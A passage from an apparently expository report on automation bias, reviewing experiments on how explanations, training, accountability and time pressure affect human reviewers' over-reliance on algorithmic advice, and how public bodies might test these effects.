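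Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. The content of the explanations may also have been unhelpful, because the estimates could be accurate even when the AI was replacing the wrong ingredient, and the main clue to its mistake was something missing from the list.

An explanation can expose a mistake only if the mistake shows up in it. If the red rating on the housing claim came with the reason "moved twice in a year", the caseworker might look in the file for the ordinary explanation. But the reasons given for a green rating would not include a forged tenancy agreement that the tool had not detected.

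More recent studies give little reason to expect more from explanations. Explaining the advice on escape routes made no significant difference to the Dutch police officers' trust in it, and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer interfaces did not help people tell good advice from bad.

Another group in the meal experiment saw the explanation plus a message giving the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. They did not do significantly better than people who saw the explanation alone. But each group had only about 44 people, and each person saw three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

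Also, a confidence level can warn the reviewer of an error only if it is lower when the tool is wrong. The swapped formulas in the Dutch probation tool could have produced wrong probabilities that looked as certain as the right ones.

### Teaching reviewers how tools fail

The best evidence on training in these experiments comes from the late 1990s, when Skitka compared three kinds of training in the flight simulator, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another learned that they had to. The third also had a lesson about people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, the two kinds of error this causes and how to avoid them.

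The students who had the lesson followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) for those told they could check and 3.31 (55%) for those told they must check. Skitka reports both differences as significant. With about 32 crews in each group, the first difference is fairly clear, but judging by the spread of the results, chance could explain the second.

Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, which made no measurable difference. A warning beside a risk score may not help either. A reminder that appears on every case doesn't show which cases need checking, so people may quickly learn to ignore it.

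The lesson did not reduce omission errors, so it might help a visa officer with a doubtful red rating, but the officer could still miss a problem when the rating is green. The experiment counted only errors on events where the aid failed, so it does not show whether the lesson made students ignore more of the aid's correct instructions.

A public body could also have staff practise on old files whose scores later turned out to be wrong. Staff would decide each case and then be shown what they had missed. They would learn how their own tool fails, rather than only that tools fail, as in a general lesson about errors. As with seeded cases, some of the scores in the practice set should be right.

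### What reviewers are accountable for

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation errors in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). People made fewer of these errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, both of which give them a reason to check the tool.

Other kinds of accountability, such as the visa officers' daily targets or IPIC's requirement that caseworkers give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, may have the opposite effect. This is an inference from the incentives, not a result of the 2000 experiment. Because the effect may depend on the kind of accountability, recommending "more accountability" is too vague to be useful.

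Who will judge the decision also matters. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) summarises a review which found that accountability usually worked best when people learned of it before deciding and did not know who would judge the decision. Reviewers in a public body usually do know, and if their manager trusts the tool, they can satisfy the manager by agreeing with it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla similarly warn in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating someone else's preferences can lead to worse decisions.

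An office could reduce this problem by choosing decisions at random, including those that followed the score, and asking reviewers to explain them to someone who has not seen the score. The reviewer would then have to defend each decision using the evidence in the file.

Other experiments on accountability have produced mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. If the groups were equal, each had only 13 people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

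The results for professional pilots were less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Public officials may resemble the pilots more than the students, since they already have professional duties and managers.

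Accountability also has drawbacks. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who expected to justify their strategy took more time than people who did not. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managerial decisions made without algorithms, found that accountability made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. Accountability could therefore lead a reviewer to defend a wrong decision more firmly.

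It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Wilkins points out that most experiments were short and that a researcher was usually present as an authority figure. A caseworker who hears in January about a possible audit may have stopped thinking about it by June.

### Pathologists under time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested time pressure with 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them qualified pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again for the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images and no time limit for the rest.

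The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, experts abandoned a right first judgement for wrong advice. The researchers report this as an automation bias rate of about 7%.

The 560 include assessments where the AI was right and assessments where the expert had been wrong from the start. Neither could produce this error. To find out how often experts gave in when they could have, the calculation needs a smaller denominator:

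$$\frac{38}{\text{assessments where the expert was first right and the AI was wrong}}$$

If the AI had been on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, the 28 experts would have received wrong advice 140 times. If their first judgement had been right in 110 of those cases, they would have given in to it in 35% of them. With ten wrong predictions and 220 right first judgements, the rate would be 17%. These inputs are hypothetical, but they show that an overall rate of 7% is compatible with a much higher rate of giving in to wrong advice.

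Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% found in other medical fields. That comparison has the same weakness. If two groups of doctors are equally easy to mislead, the group with the less accurate tool will have a higher overall rate because it receives wrong advice more often.

In another 29 assessments, the AI led experts to correct a wrong first judgement. By the 25% standard, it therefore did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average when they had the AI. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results can be true because estimates can improve on most images while a few others move to the wrong side of the 25% line.

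Some of these changes might have happened without the AI. An expert could estimate 27% one day and 24% two weeks later just because the task is difficult. A second round without the AI would have shown how often this happens. It would also have helped separate the benefit of the AI from the effect of practice, since every expert first saw the images without the AI.

The experts abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 of 280 assessments under each condition. A rough 95% interval for the difference is plus or minus four percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

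The mistakes did appear to get worse. Among these 19 assessments in each condition, the average distance from the true percentage was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. The 8.4-point difference is tentative because its approximate 95% interval runs from −4 to 21. Rosbach and colleagues treat the difference as descriptive.

There is firmer evidence that time pressure made experts rely more on the AI. The researchers measured how far each final estimate had moved from the expert's first estimate towards the AI's prediction. For example, an expert who first estimated 40%, saw a prediction of 60% and settled on 50% had moved halfway, a score of 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, though relying less could also lead them to ignore good advice.

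The experiment only modestly supports the idea that more time reduces over-reliance, since removing the time limit did not reduce the number of abandoned judgements. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study which found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, and another which found that they relied less.

The researchers also acknowledge that a countdown on a single image is very different from a heavy caseload. The experts could see all the relevant evidence at once, whereas a benefits caseworker may need ten minutes to find the right page. More time could matter more in casework, particularly for omission errors.

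The effect of extra time may also depend on when it comes. In the meal experiment's waiting design, people had 30 seconds to think before the suggestion appeared. If the extra time came after the score appeared, reviewers could spend it looking for evidence that supports the score. Even a 30-second wait would add nearly 40 minutes a day for a visa officer with 75 green applications.

### Fewer wrong scores followed, more right scores overridden

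Any change that makes reviewers more sceptical may lead them to reject right scores as well as wrong ones. Suppose a change lowers the over-reliance rate by $a$ and raises the under-reliance rate by $b$. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of right decisions then changes by

$$P(W)\,a - P(R)\,b$$

where $P(W)$ and $P(R)$ are again the shares of wrong and right scores. If most scores are right, even a small rise in wrongful overrides can cancel a large fall in over-reliance.

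The meal experiment seems to illustrate this. Forcing people to think made them 19 percentage points more likely to find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but success over all meals rose only from 56% to 57%. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, and the rounded averages imply that success on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%, which almost cancelled out the gain.

The same changes would cause more errors than they prevented in an office with a more accurate tool. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases with 60 wrong scores, as in the hypothetical North and South offices, a 19-point improvement on the wrong scores would correct about 11 more decisions, while a five-point loss on the 940 right scores would make 47 more decisions wrong. To break even, the office would have to keep the increase in overrides of right scores to about 1.2 points.

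Officials may do better than this if they have information that the tool lacks, as the Allegheny screeners did. One of the two mistakes may also do more harm than the other. A child-protection office might accept several unnecessary visits to avoid leaving one child in danger, but a visa office might not accept several wrongful refusals to stop one overstayer. Whichever mistake an office is more willing to accept, it needs to test a change on both right and wrong scores.

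Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where this is likely to improve the decision. For instance, when a file contains recent information that the tool does not use, an office could ask staff for a decision before showing them the score. This would save time and prompt staff to question fewer correct scores, but the office would have to predict which scores are likely to be wrong.

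### Evidence from officials on real cases

The participants in these experiments were online workers choosing ingredients, students and pilots in simulators, and specialists looking at archived images. The specialists' results show that expertise does not remove the influence of wrong advice. But their experiment only compared two time limits, so it cannot show whether deciding before seeing the advice, or better training, would make them more independent.

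The Colorado child-protection trial is closer to what a public body needs, because its teams discussed real families and heard the allegation before checking the score. But every team with access to scores followed this order, so the trial tested access to a score rather than the order of the evidence.

A public body could test when to show the score by randomly assigning real cases to two groups. In one, the score would appear when the official opens the file. In the other, it would appear only after the official has recorded a first decision. Blind review of a random sample from each group would show how the timing affected over-reliance and wrongful overrides. The public body could also compare how long cases took in each group.
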